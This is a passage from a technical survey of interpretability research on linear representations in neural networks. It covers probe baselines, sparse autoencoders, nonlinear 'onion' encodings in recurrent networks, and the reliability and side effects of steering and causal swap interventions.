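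p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / 101.

The first experiment used 1,000 film reviews and BERT, a transformer with activations of 768 numbers. Probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish trained BERT from the random copies at any layer. The example of random word vectors shows how this can happen, since an untrained transformer's residual stream still carries the token embeddings. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and more data might have made it significant.

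For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In the third experiment, which predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M, the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variance in the coordinates (an R² of 0.45). Passing them through random layers reduced R² to about 0.38, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. Keeping the trained embeddings tests what training added in the later layers, while randomising the whole model tests what training added in total.

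Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why linear probes succeed on random networks. Under mild conditions on the target, a linear probe can recover it to any desired accuracy from a sufficiently wide layer of random features. In a simulation, they passed two numbers between −1 and 1 through 256 random cosine functions and fed the result into a small network. When the network's weights were random, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the network was about 100 neurons wide. The probe did no better on a trained network.

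Real networks were not at that limit. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes of people and animals in each of two visual styles and trained probes to predict 12 position coordinates from DINOv3, a vision transformer. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained one with random weights. However, the probes included a penalty on large weights, which disadvantaged the untrained network because its activations varied less. When they tuned the penalty separately for each network, as a fair comparison requires, the untrained network's score doubled to 0.66.

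They also reversed the probe, predicting the activations from the 12 coordinates. The coordinates accounted for 18% of the variance in the trained network's activations and 2% in the random one's. This reverse score separates the two networks far more clearly than the forward score does, but it tests whether the chosen features dominate the activation, which is a stronger claim than decodability. If an activation held 100 independent features of equal variance, each on its own axis, each would be perfectly decodable but account for only 1% of the variance. A low reverse score is therefore not evidence against a feature being linearly encoded. On two other sets of images, the trained network had a higher forward score than the random one but a lower reverse score.

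### What would make a probe result stronger

One good sign is that a probe succeeds with little training data. With far fewer examples than dimensions, many hyperplanes fit the training data, and most of them would fail on new inputs. A probe that still does well on new inputs must have found a large, consistent difference. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400, and found that tagging needed fewer examples than the random control. Lee and colleagues describe a related measure by Voita and Titov, based on description length, that accounts for both the data a probe needs and its final accuracy.

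The margin, the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest activation, measures how far apart the classes are. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes it as the degree of separation, whereas accuracy only shows that the classes are separated. Arbitrary labels leave very little margin in high dimension. If 4,096 activations of length 1 are all at right angles to one another and half are labeled yes, some hyperplane separates the two halves, but the best possible margin is 1/√4096, or 1/64. If a real feature shifted every yes activation by 1 along the feature's direction and nothing else varied in that direction, the margin would be 1/2 however many activations there were.

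Researchers can also limit the dimensions available to the probe. Hewitt and Liang restricted their linear probe to ten inner products for predicting the 45 tags. Tagging accuracy hardly changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%, while accuracy on random tags dropped from 71.2% to 64.0%. This restriction makes no difference to a yes/no probe, which uses only one inner product anyway, but researchers can instead project the activations onto a small subspace before applying the probe.

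*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does this for whether a model's answer is correct. In all 11 models, probes worked best with 2 to 8 dimensions and got worse with more. For GPT-2, the score fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. This suggests a few directions carry most of the signal. But the exact count is uncertain, because the labels were used to choose the subspace and extra dimensions encourage overfitting when labels are limited.

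A probe should also decode a named feature more easily than an arbitrary one. Eight experimental conditions, for example, can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and people have words for only a few of these divisions. If probes can learn all 35 equally well, success on the division called "animate" doesn't show anything special about animacy.

Neuroscientists call this capacity for arbitrary divisions "shattering dimensionality". *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) measures it in language models, with shuffled labels as the baseline. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) makes the task harder by projecting the activations onto random subspaces, and finds how few dimensions a probe needs to separate one class from the rest.

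Transfer to new kinds of input is probably the most demanding of these tests, because a correlation that holds in one dataset often fails in another. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) connects transfer with the subspace sense. Suppose the average activation for red circles is subtracted from the average for red squares, and likewise for blue circles and squares. If the two differences are parallel, a probe for shape trained on red objects should work on blue ones, but if they are at right angles, the red direction gives no information about the shape of blue objects. Under mild assumptions, the cosine between the two differences predicts how the probe's error changes.

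When Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on scenes in one visual style and tested them on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. The predicted positions were also on the wrong scale and needed recalibrating before they were usable, so the direction carried over better than the values. Even when a probe fails to transfer, a common probe may still exist, since training on both styles might find a different direction that works for both.

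### What the next layer can read

The best reply to all these doubts is Elhage and colleagues' point about linear accessibility, that the next layer takes inner products too. A neuron there computes σ(⟨w, h⟩ + c), where w is its weight vector, c a constant and σ a simple nonlinear function, so setting w = b gives it the same inner product as the probe, ⟨b, h⟩. Attention blocks also start with linear functions of the activation.

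The nonlinear function gives a single neuron no advantage over a linear probe in detecting a yes/no feature. Garg and colleagues point out that an increasing σ keeps the readings in the same order. If a neuron's output is above zero exactly when the feature is present, then some threshold on ⟨w, h⟩ already separates the two cases. One such neuron can therefore detect in one step only the features that a linear probe can separate.

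This argument applies equally to features inherited from the input and to functions that a random layer happens to make readable, both of which a later layer can use. The baselines help explain why a feature is decodable and whether training contributed, but they don't make it any less decodable.

Restricting probes to linear ones is useful because, as *Excess Separability* notes, a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. A text determines its own grammar, topic and sentiment, so such a probe would almost always find them. A linear probe tests whether the network holds the information in a linearly readable form, so its failure is only weak evidence that a feature is absent. Lee and colleagues cite work by White and others in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

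The analogy between probe and neuron is limited because, in most transformers, layer normalisation rescales the activation before the next block receives it. Multiplying h by a positive number preserves the sign of ⟨b, h⟩ but not its size, so a graded value that a probe recovers exactly may reach the next block divided by a factor that varies from text to text.

When a linear probe can decode a feature, the next layer could read it too, but may not. As Garg and colleagues observe, a layer with d₂ neurons amounts to only d₂ linear probes, and nothing guarantees that any of them points along b. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful probe is evidence that the model has formed the representation. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

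## The additive sense: activations as sums of feature vectors

A linear probe can read one feature correctly and still leave most of the activation unexplained. The additive sense is about the whole activation. With a constant term included, its formula is

h(x) = a₀ + z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ.

The term a₀ is the activation of a text with no features. Subtracting one activation from another cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues left it out of their definition.

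### Composition as addition, intensity as scaling

In the Anthropic note that separated the two claims in Elhage and colleagues' definition, Olah argued that whether features add together matters far more than whether each is one-dimensional. If some features need several dimensions, most interpretability work can continue with little change. But if features don't behave linearly, researchers have to reopen basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

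Olah gives two conditions for linear behaviour. The first, composition as addition, is that features present together contribute the sum of what each contributes alone. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a stronger feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction.

A feature with several dimensions can meet both conditions. Suppose a model represents colour on a wheel, where the angle θ is the hue and the radius r is how prominent the colour is in the text. Colour contributes (r cos θ, r sin θ, 0), and a second feature, whether the text is a question, contributes (0, 0, q). The activation is their sum, (r cos θ, r sin θ, q). Doubling the prominence of red doubles the first two numbers but doesn't change the hue, and as r falls to zero, colour's contribution falls to zero for every hue.

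Each hue is then a ray from the centre and behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so a probe can still find a direction for red. The conditions would fail if red moved towards orange as it became more prominent, or if the wheel changed shape in questions.

Whether the wheel is one feature or many is partly a matter of taste. Olah suggests continuity as a sign of a single feature, for example if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Peng and colleagues argue that one-dimensional features can produce such curves by occurring together, even if their vectors are unrelated.

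### What gives the sum content

On its own, the claim that activations are sums of feature vectors is nearly empty. Any activation (h₁, …, h_d) equals h₁e₁ + … + h_d e_d, where eᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. If "the value of neuron i on this text" counts as a feature, the claim is true of every network. A dictionary, meaning the full set of feature vectors, could also contain one vector for every text in the dataset, which would fit those texts perfectly without predicting anything about a new one.

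Sparsity rules out the neuron-by-neuron version, in which nearly every term is non-zero. If at most K features are present in any text, each activation must lie in one of a limited number of K-dimensional slices of the space. For example, with four feature vectors in three dimensions and K = 1, every activation lies on one of four lines through a₀, and a single activation elsewhere would refute the claim. Fixing the dictionary before looking at new texts rules out the version with one vector per text.

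New combinations of features give the sharpest prediction. If "cat" and "happy" are each either present or absent, and nothing else changes, then

h(both) − h(cat only) − h(happy only) + h(neither) = 0,

because (a₀ + a₁ + a₂) − (a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₂) + a₀ = 0. Three activations predict the fourth. A network with a neuron that responds only to happy cats would break the equation. One could rescue additivity by adding "happy cat" as a feature of its own, but 100 features have 4,950 pairs, and a dictionary that needs a new vector for each pair has given up the claim.

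Peng and colleagues proved that such restrictions can determine the dictionary completely. Suppose a dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most K features per text, no combination of up to 2K of its vectors comes close to cancelling out, and texts combine the features freely enough. Then no other dictionary of this kind can describe the activations with fewer features per text, and any smaller one requires at least 2K features for some text.

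Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who always sees a tree beside a pavement and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a lone tree, that person then needs two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree". The theorem doesn't show that real networks have such a dictionary, and Peng and colleagues accept that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

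Real features don't combine freely, since every text about dogs is also about animals. If "animal" has vector a and strength p, and "dog" has vector d and strength q, then for any number λ

p·a + q·d = (p + λq)·a + q·(d − λa).

For λ ≥ 0, "animal" and "dog" are each present in the same texts on both sides, so the activations don't determine how much of the animal vector belongs in the dog vector.

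### Sparse autoencoders as a test

A sparse autoencoder builds the additive model into its design. It computes a strength for each feature and then a reconstruction ĥ of the activation:

zᵢ = σ(⟨bᵢ, h⟩ + cᵢ), ĥ = a₀ + z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ.

The function σ sets most strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) treats this design as the working form of the linear representation hypothesis and proposes a quadratic alternative. Garg and colleagues point out that the design also assumes decodability, because each strength is computed from an inner product with h. A poor reconstruction could therefore mean that the activation isn't a sparse sum, or that it is a sparse sum but its features are hard to read linearly.

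Reconstructions of real activations are never exact, and the error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Missing features would produce this kind of error. If the dictionary lacks feature i, the error includes zᵢaᵢ, which is linearly predictable from the activation if a linear probe could recover zᵢ.

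The rest of the error, the nonlinear part, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token was fixed. A better search for the strengths reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. New autoencoders trained on the two parts left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part, compared with 54% in the linear part. Engels and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries may never remove the nonlinear error.

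Engels and colleagues also tested additivity by checking whether a linear function of h could predict the activation's squared length, ‖h‖². If the feature vectors are nearly orthogonal, ‖h‖² is roughly the sum of zᵢ²‖aᵢ‖². If each feature also has about the same strength whenever it is present, zᵢ² is roughly proportional to zᵢ, so a linear prediction should work. It worked almost perfectly, which they found reassuring. But one very large coordinate could produce the same result. If h₁ dominates the length and varies only slightly around its mean m, ‖h‖² is roughly 2m·h₁ − m² plus a constant, which is also linear in h.

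Autoencoders make mistakes even on data made from known features, so the nonlinear error doesn't refute the hypothesis either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance in synthetic data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. On real language-model activations, baselines with frozen components matched fully trained autoencoders in reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger synthetic datasets in which the hypothesis is true by construction. On these datasets, one type of autoencoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between feature vectors, without learning the features.

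Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie on one line. Take activations of the form (t, 0, 0) with t > 0. The vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) sum to (1.2, 0, 0), so giving each a strength of t/1.2 reconstructs every activation exactly. The vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) do equally well. Neither dictionary contains the true direction, (1, 0, 0), which would need only one feature. If an autoencoder may use two features per input, all three options give zero reconstruction error, so sparsity picks out the true dictionary only when the limit on active features is right.

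A reconstruction can also have low error but lose a feature. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared error doesn't measure whether a property is still predictable from the reconstruction. A feature that accounts for 0.1% of the variance could disappear and add only that amount to the error.

The stability of dictionaries is better evidence. Peng and colleagues predicted from the additive model that larger dictionaries should keep the most common features and add rarer ones. Earlier studies had instead found that broad features split into narrow ones as dictionaries grow, and that autoencoders differing only in their random starting point learn different features. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the vectors in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close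 match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger one. Between dictionaries trained on different data, 26% to 59% of the vectors matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components, the directions of greatest variance.

Their account also explains splitting. With room for one feature, an autoencoder learns "pet". With room for two, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. A feature for words beginning with "a" did vanish in medium-sized dictionaries and return in the largest. It no longer vanished when the smaller autoencoders could use as many features per text as the largest, so too tight a limit on features per text may have caused the disappearance.

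These results make a shared set of feature vectors more plausible, at least in embedding models. Peng and colleagues leave the residual streams of language models to future work. The matches show that different autoencoders find many of the same vectors, but not that activations are exact sums of those vectors.

### Predicting unseen combinations

Researchers can also choose the features themselves and test the prediction about new combinations. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They used 2,458 sentences from dialogues with virtual assistants, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as location, genre and theatre name. They averaged the embeddings of the sentences that shared each of the 90 combinations of labels. They then left one combination out, fitted a vector for every concept to the other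 89 averages, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its concepts.

The baseline is the same procedure with the concept labels shuffled. The table gives the cosine between the predicted and true averages and how often the true average was among the five nearest to the prediction.

| Embedding model | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | In nearest five, true labels | In nearest five, shuffled labels |
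|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

The cosines mean little without the baseline, because Llama scores 0.815 even with meaningless labels, and an untrained BERT scores 0.988 with either the real labels or the meaningless ones. The nearest-five results are more informative, and the sums clearly predict something about new combinations.

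It is less clear that the networks learned this additive structure. SBERT's vectors scored 59% both before the first transformer layer and after the last, with a peak of 66% in between. BERT scored 44% before training and 48% after two million steps. Much of the additivity may come from the words in the sentences, especially since the SBERT and Llama embeddings are averages over tokens.

Shuffled labels are also an easy baseline to beat. Suppose the activation were z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₁z₂g, with an extra vector g whenever both features are present. True labels would still predict this activation far better than shuffled ones, even though it isn't additive. Lee and colleagues point out more generally that such tests can reject a null hypothesis without establishing a linear representation. A stronger test would check whether adding interaction terms like z₁z₂g improves predictions for new combinations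 of features.

Guo and colleagues found that additive predictions were much more accurate for some kinds of data than for others. For a film recommender, they predicted the average vector of users of a given gender and age group with a cosine of 0.97. For single words, where the vector for "weightily" should be the sum of those for "weight", "y" and "ly", the cosine was only 0.44. Averaging over many users removes what is peculiar to each, so the higher figure describes groups rather than individual activations.

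### Features that mark presence and features that encode a value

The strength zᵢ can mark whether something is present or encode a number, such as a longitude. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of feature presence-coding and the second value-coding. They define a feature as presence-coding if a linear probe can recover a class, and as value-coding if it can recover a number.

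For value-coding features, the researchers trained a small network to give the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Coordinates make the task easy, because the network can subtract them. Linear probes trained on some of the cities' vectors predicted the coordinates of other cities with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates and replaced everything else with its average, the network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22.4%. They got similar results with a network that was trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and encodes sines and cosines.

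Such a network fits the additive formula, with longitude and latitude as strengths, but "intensity" is the wrong word for them. A longitude of zero still specifies a position, and doubling the longitude vector changes the position instead of intensifying it. Value-coding features also suit sparse autoencoders poorly. Every city has both coordinates, so these features are always present rather than sparse, and an autoencoder that allows only positive strengths needs separate vectors for east and west.

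Presence-coding features can form similar patterns for a different reason. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Its vectors for the months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. The overlap between vectors let "December" help the network reconstruct "Christmas". For 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better from the full list than from the word alone. In the city network, by contrast, no pair of cities appeared more than once, so the map couldn't have come from such correlations.

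### Recurrent networks that encode position by scale

The clearest failure of intensity as scaling comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that update a single activation at each token, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30. After the last token, that activation has to hold the whole sequence.

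They first looked for a separate subspace for each position, using a learned rotation to choose the subspaces. They ran the network on two sequences, replaced the part of one activation that should encode a given position with the same part of the other, and checked whether the output changed accordingly. When this failed in the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, which failed in the smallest.

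The gates, which control how much new input enters the activation, suggested another explanation. In the largest network, the gates for different coordinates closed sharply at different positions. In a network with 64 coordinates, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

Csordás and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that multiplies the scale by 0.4 at every step. Let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1). The sequence BA gives

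(0, 1) + 0.4·(1, 0) = (0.4, 1).

The largest number identifies B as the first token. Subtracting B leaves (0.4, 0), which identifies A as the second. The network can peel off the tokens this way because it receives each output token as its next input. Any factor below 0.5 works, since the total weight of all later tokens is then smaller than the weight of the current one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

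To test it in the trained networks, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, allowing the scale to differ between coordinates. To replace one token with another, they added the difference between the two token vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position. They also trained probes to recover the sequence from the activation, including one that removes one token at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each network size.

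| | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sequence | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapping subspaces for single positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swapping subspaces for neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Adding a rescaled token difference | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| MLP probe | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
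| Peeling probe | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The rescaled edit also works in the large networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence for onions comes from the two smallest networks, where the linear methods fail and the scale-based ones work. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the failure. When the researchers trained networks of 64 coordinates without feeding the outputs back in, a linear probe reached 89% and swapping pairs worked 95% of the time. These results also show that their method can find linear subspaces in networks of that size.

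Intensity as scaling fails in an onion representation because a longer A vector means that A comes earlier, not that there is more of it. Composition as addition still holds if "A in first place" and "A in second place" are treated as two features, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.4, 0), because the activation is then a sum of fixed vectors. But these features share a direction, so the first at intensity 0.4 is indistinguishable from the second, and Peng and colleagues' condition that feature vectors must not cancel out excludes them.

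Linear decodability fails too. The four sequences of length two have the activations AA (1.4, 0), AB (1, 0.4), BA (0.4, 1) and BB (0, 1.4). These points lie on a line in that order. A is in second place in AA and BA but not in AB or BB, so the two classes alternate along the line and no linear probe can separate them.

The result is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis that networks encode every feature as a direction. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers, which have to fit many features into a limited residual stream, could learn something similar, but they tested only GRUs. An onion representation suits tasks that require the tokens in a fixed order, and it can't give direct access to a token in the middle.

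## The intervention sense: changing a concept by adding a vector

The intervention sense is about how an activation affects later layers. An activation can be an exact sum of feature vectors even if some of those vectors have no effect on later layers.

### A target that rises and other concepts that stay put

As the coefficient c grows, adding c times the steering vector s must make the concept steadily more likely in the output, while the odds for every concept that can vary freely of it stay the same. Researchers call the second requirement selectivity. (It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is a score for probes.)

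Park and colleagues express both requirements as comparisons within pairs of words. For gender, as c increases, the probability of "queen" given a choice between "king" and "queen" must rise, while the probability of "King" given a choice between "King" and "king" must stay constant.

A perfectly selective vector can still change the total probability of capitalised words. Suppose a model gives "king" 50%, "King" 10%, "queen" 10% and "Queen" 30%, and a vector makes both female words 3.5 times as likely relative to the male ones. The new probabilities are 25%, 5%, 17.5% and 52.5%. The vector is perfectly selective because the odds of "King" against "king" are still 1 to 5 and those of "Queen" against "queen" are still 3 to 1, but the total for capitalised words rises from 40% to 57.5%.

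Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 7B with prompts such as "Long live the". A theorem about the output layer allowed them to compute a gender vector from differences between words. They added this vector to the final activation with a coefficient from 0 to 0.4. At 0, the most likely next word was "king". At 0.1 it was "Queen", and from 0.2 onwards it was "queen". By 0.3, "king" was no longer in the top five, which included "lady", "woman" and "women".

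To check selectivity, they plotted two log-odds for a set of such prompts. The gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change those of "King" over "king". A French-to-Spanish vector, which should affect neither, left both roughly unchanged.

The selectivity wasn't exact. An exactly selective vector would have kept the odds between "Queen" and "queen" constant, but "Queen" ranked above "queen" at coefficients of 0 and 0.1 and below it from 0.2 on.

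### How often selectivity fails

In the cat-and-happy example, adding either the representation vector for "happy", (1, 1), or the probe vector for "happy", (0, 1), raises the happy reading by 1. Adding the representation vector doesn't change the cat reading, but adding the probe vector lowers it by 1. Both interventions would look successful in an experiment that measured only happiness.

Many steering experiments come close to this. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that researchers usually check side effects on a few hand-picked measures. Ong and colleagues instead scored 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, each time they steered one of them. They built each vector by subtracting one average activation from another and tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

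The target behaviours mostly responded as the definition requires. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors reliably changed their own behaviour, and scores changed almost linearly with c as long as the text stayed coherent. The vectors did much worse on selectivity, because steering one behaviour also significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

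Some of these side effects don't count against selectivity, because the behaviours can't vary independently. A model can hardly become more thorough without becoming less concise. A single contrast, between longer, more explanatory answers and shorter ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. But roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed that contrast.

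The effects were also often lopsided. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so no measure of it could predict this difference.

Prompting the model for the concept is a useful baseline, because some side effects may come with the concept however one produces it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, measuring fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and other side effects. No activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intervention. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, had checked only fluency and whether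 the model still followed its instructions.

These are failures of particular vectors. The intervention sense requires only that some selective vector exists, and subtracting averages may not find it.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Adding a vector is one of three common ways to edit an activation:

h′ = h + c·s.

If this works, moving along s is enough to make the model express the concept, but the model may express it by other means when nobody intervenes.

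Removing a component tests whether the model depends on a direction. If u is a vector of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − ⟨u, h⟩u,

after which every activation has a reading of 0 along u. If a model then stops matching pronouns to the gender of the subject, it relied on something along u. If nothing changes, the model may not use that direction, or other components may have compensated.

Zero isn't always a neutral value. If positive reviews have a component of 5 along u and negative ones have 3, setting the component to 0 could make every review look extremely negative. Replacing it with its average, 4, avoids this.

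Yao and colleagues point out that adding and removing involve different mathematical objects. Doubling s doubles the shift, whereas removal depends only on the line u lies along. Success with both therefore doesn't automatically support a single claim about "the direction" of a concept.

Swapping replaces one input's component with another's. To swap from input A into input B along a vector v of length 1, researchers compute

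h′ = h_B + (⟨v, h_A⟩ − ⟨v, h_B⟩)v.

For example, B could be "The man ran down the street because" and A the same sentence about a woman. If v carries the subject's gender, the model should continue B with "she" after the swap, and the reverse swap should produce "he". A successful swap supports the claim that this component holds the value the model uses. That claim is more specific than the one addition supports, because the size of the edit comes from real inputs instead of a coefficient that researchers can tune.

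Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns where to swap. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with a named variable, such as the subject's gender, and work out what its output would be if that variable took its value from another input. Training then adjusts a rotation R until swapping the first k coordinates of the rotated activation gives the same outputs:

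h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_B + D R h_A].

Here I is the identity matrix, and D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the swapped part holds only the named variable. In one of the original experiments, the variable was whether one word entails another. The search found a perfect match, but the representation could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the words.

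Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared edits that remove a concept with edits that replace its value with the opposite one. They used BERT and sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the missing verb should agree with "boy". A good edit completely changes the encoded grammatical number of "boy" and leaves that of "keys" alone. They scored each edit on both criteria with separately trained probes and combined the scores by their harmonic mean, so that an edit that does nothing can't score well just because it leaves "keys" alone.

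Removal was far less reliable than writing in the opposite value, and no method was reliable at every layer. Linear edits did better in later layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers, so a method that works near the output may not work in the middle of the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a more powerful edit may change the target more completely but also cause more unintended changes, which makes it hard to tell which of the two effects changed the output.

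### Activations that no input produces

All three edits can create activations that the model would never compute itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both natural activations, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

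Grant and colleagues found such shifts with difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, since some shifts are harmless. If a later layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W and the edit adds a vector δ with Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) = Wh, so the edit doesn't change that layer's result. But an unnatural activation can also trigger computations that are normally inactive, and these can produce the expected output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

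Large steering vectors make this more likely. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used vectors much larger than the model's natural changes, so it compared their effects with those of other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54, while three vectors for other purposes scored 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector scored 0.18, so a random control alone would have made the Qwen effect look specific to the intended vector.

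A further test changed which labels the models should use for their answers. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse to match. So even in Llama, the vector did not seem to recreate the state the model normally uses to work out its answer.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its activation is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

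y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Only the third coordinate passes information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Inputs 2 and 6 have activations (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6). Replacing the first activation's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the second's changes the reading along v from 2/√2 to 6/√2, which adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The new activation is (4, 2, 2), and the output is 2·2 + 2 = 6, the same as for input 6.

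The direction v nevertheless leaves out the coordinate that carries the signal. Swapping along v changes the dormant second coordinate only because the inputs differ in the first. Swapping the first two coordinates in full gives (6, 0, 2), and the output stays at 2 because the dormant coordinate has its natural value of 0.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention blocks pass on the position of the repeated name and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Distributed alignment search still found a direction inside that MLP that seemed to carry the position. Swapping only the component along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Swapping the MLP's entire inner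 activation, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%.

The inner activation has 3,072 numbers, which a matrix compresses to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with a reduction of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

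### Matching any network to any algorithm

Every swap so far has used a rotation to choose the coordinates. One could instead use any reversible function φ, replace part of φ(h_B) with the same part of φ(h_A), and apply φ in reverse. This would allow for features that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it also makes the test empty. Some φ gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for its task if five conditions hold:

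- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs have different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be lined up with the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The conditions show roughly why the theorem holds. Since no two inputs share an activation, φ can work like a lookup table, placing the algorithm's value for each input in the coordinates to be swapped. A swap may produce a combination that no input has. But for any output the algorithm requires, some activation produces it, and the inverse of φ can map the combination to that activation.

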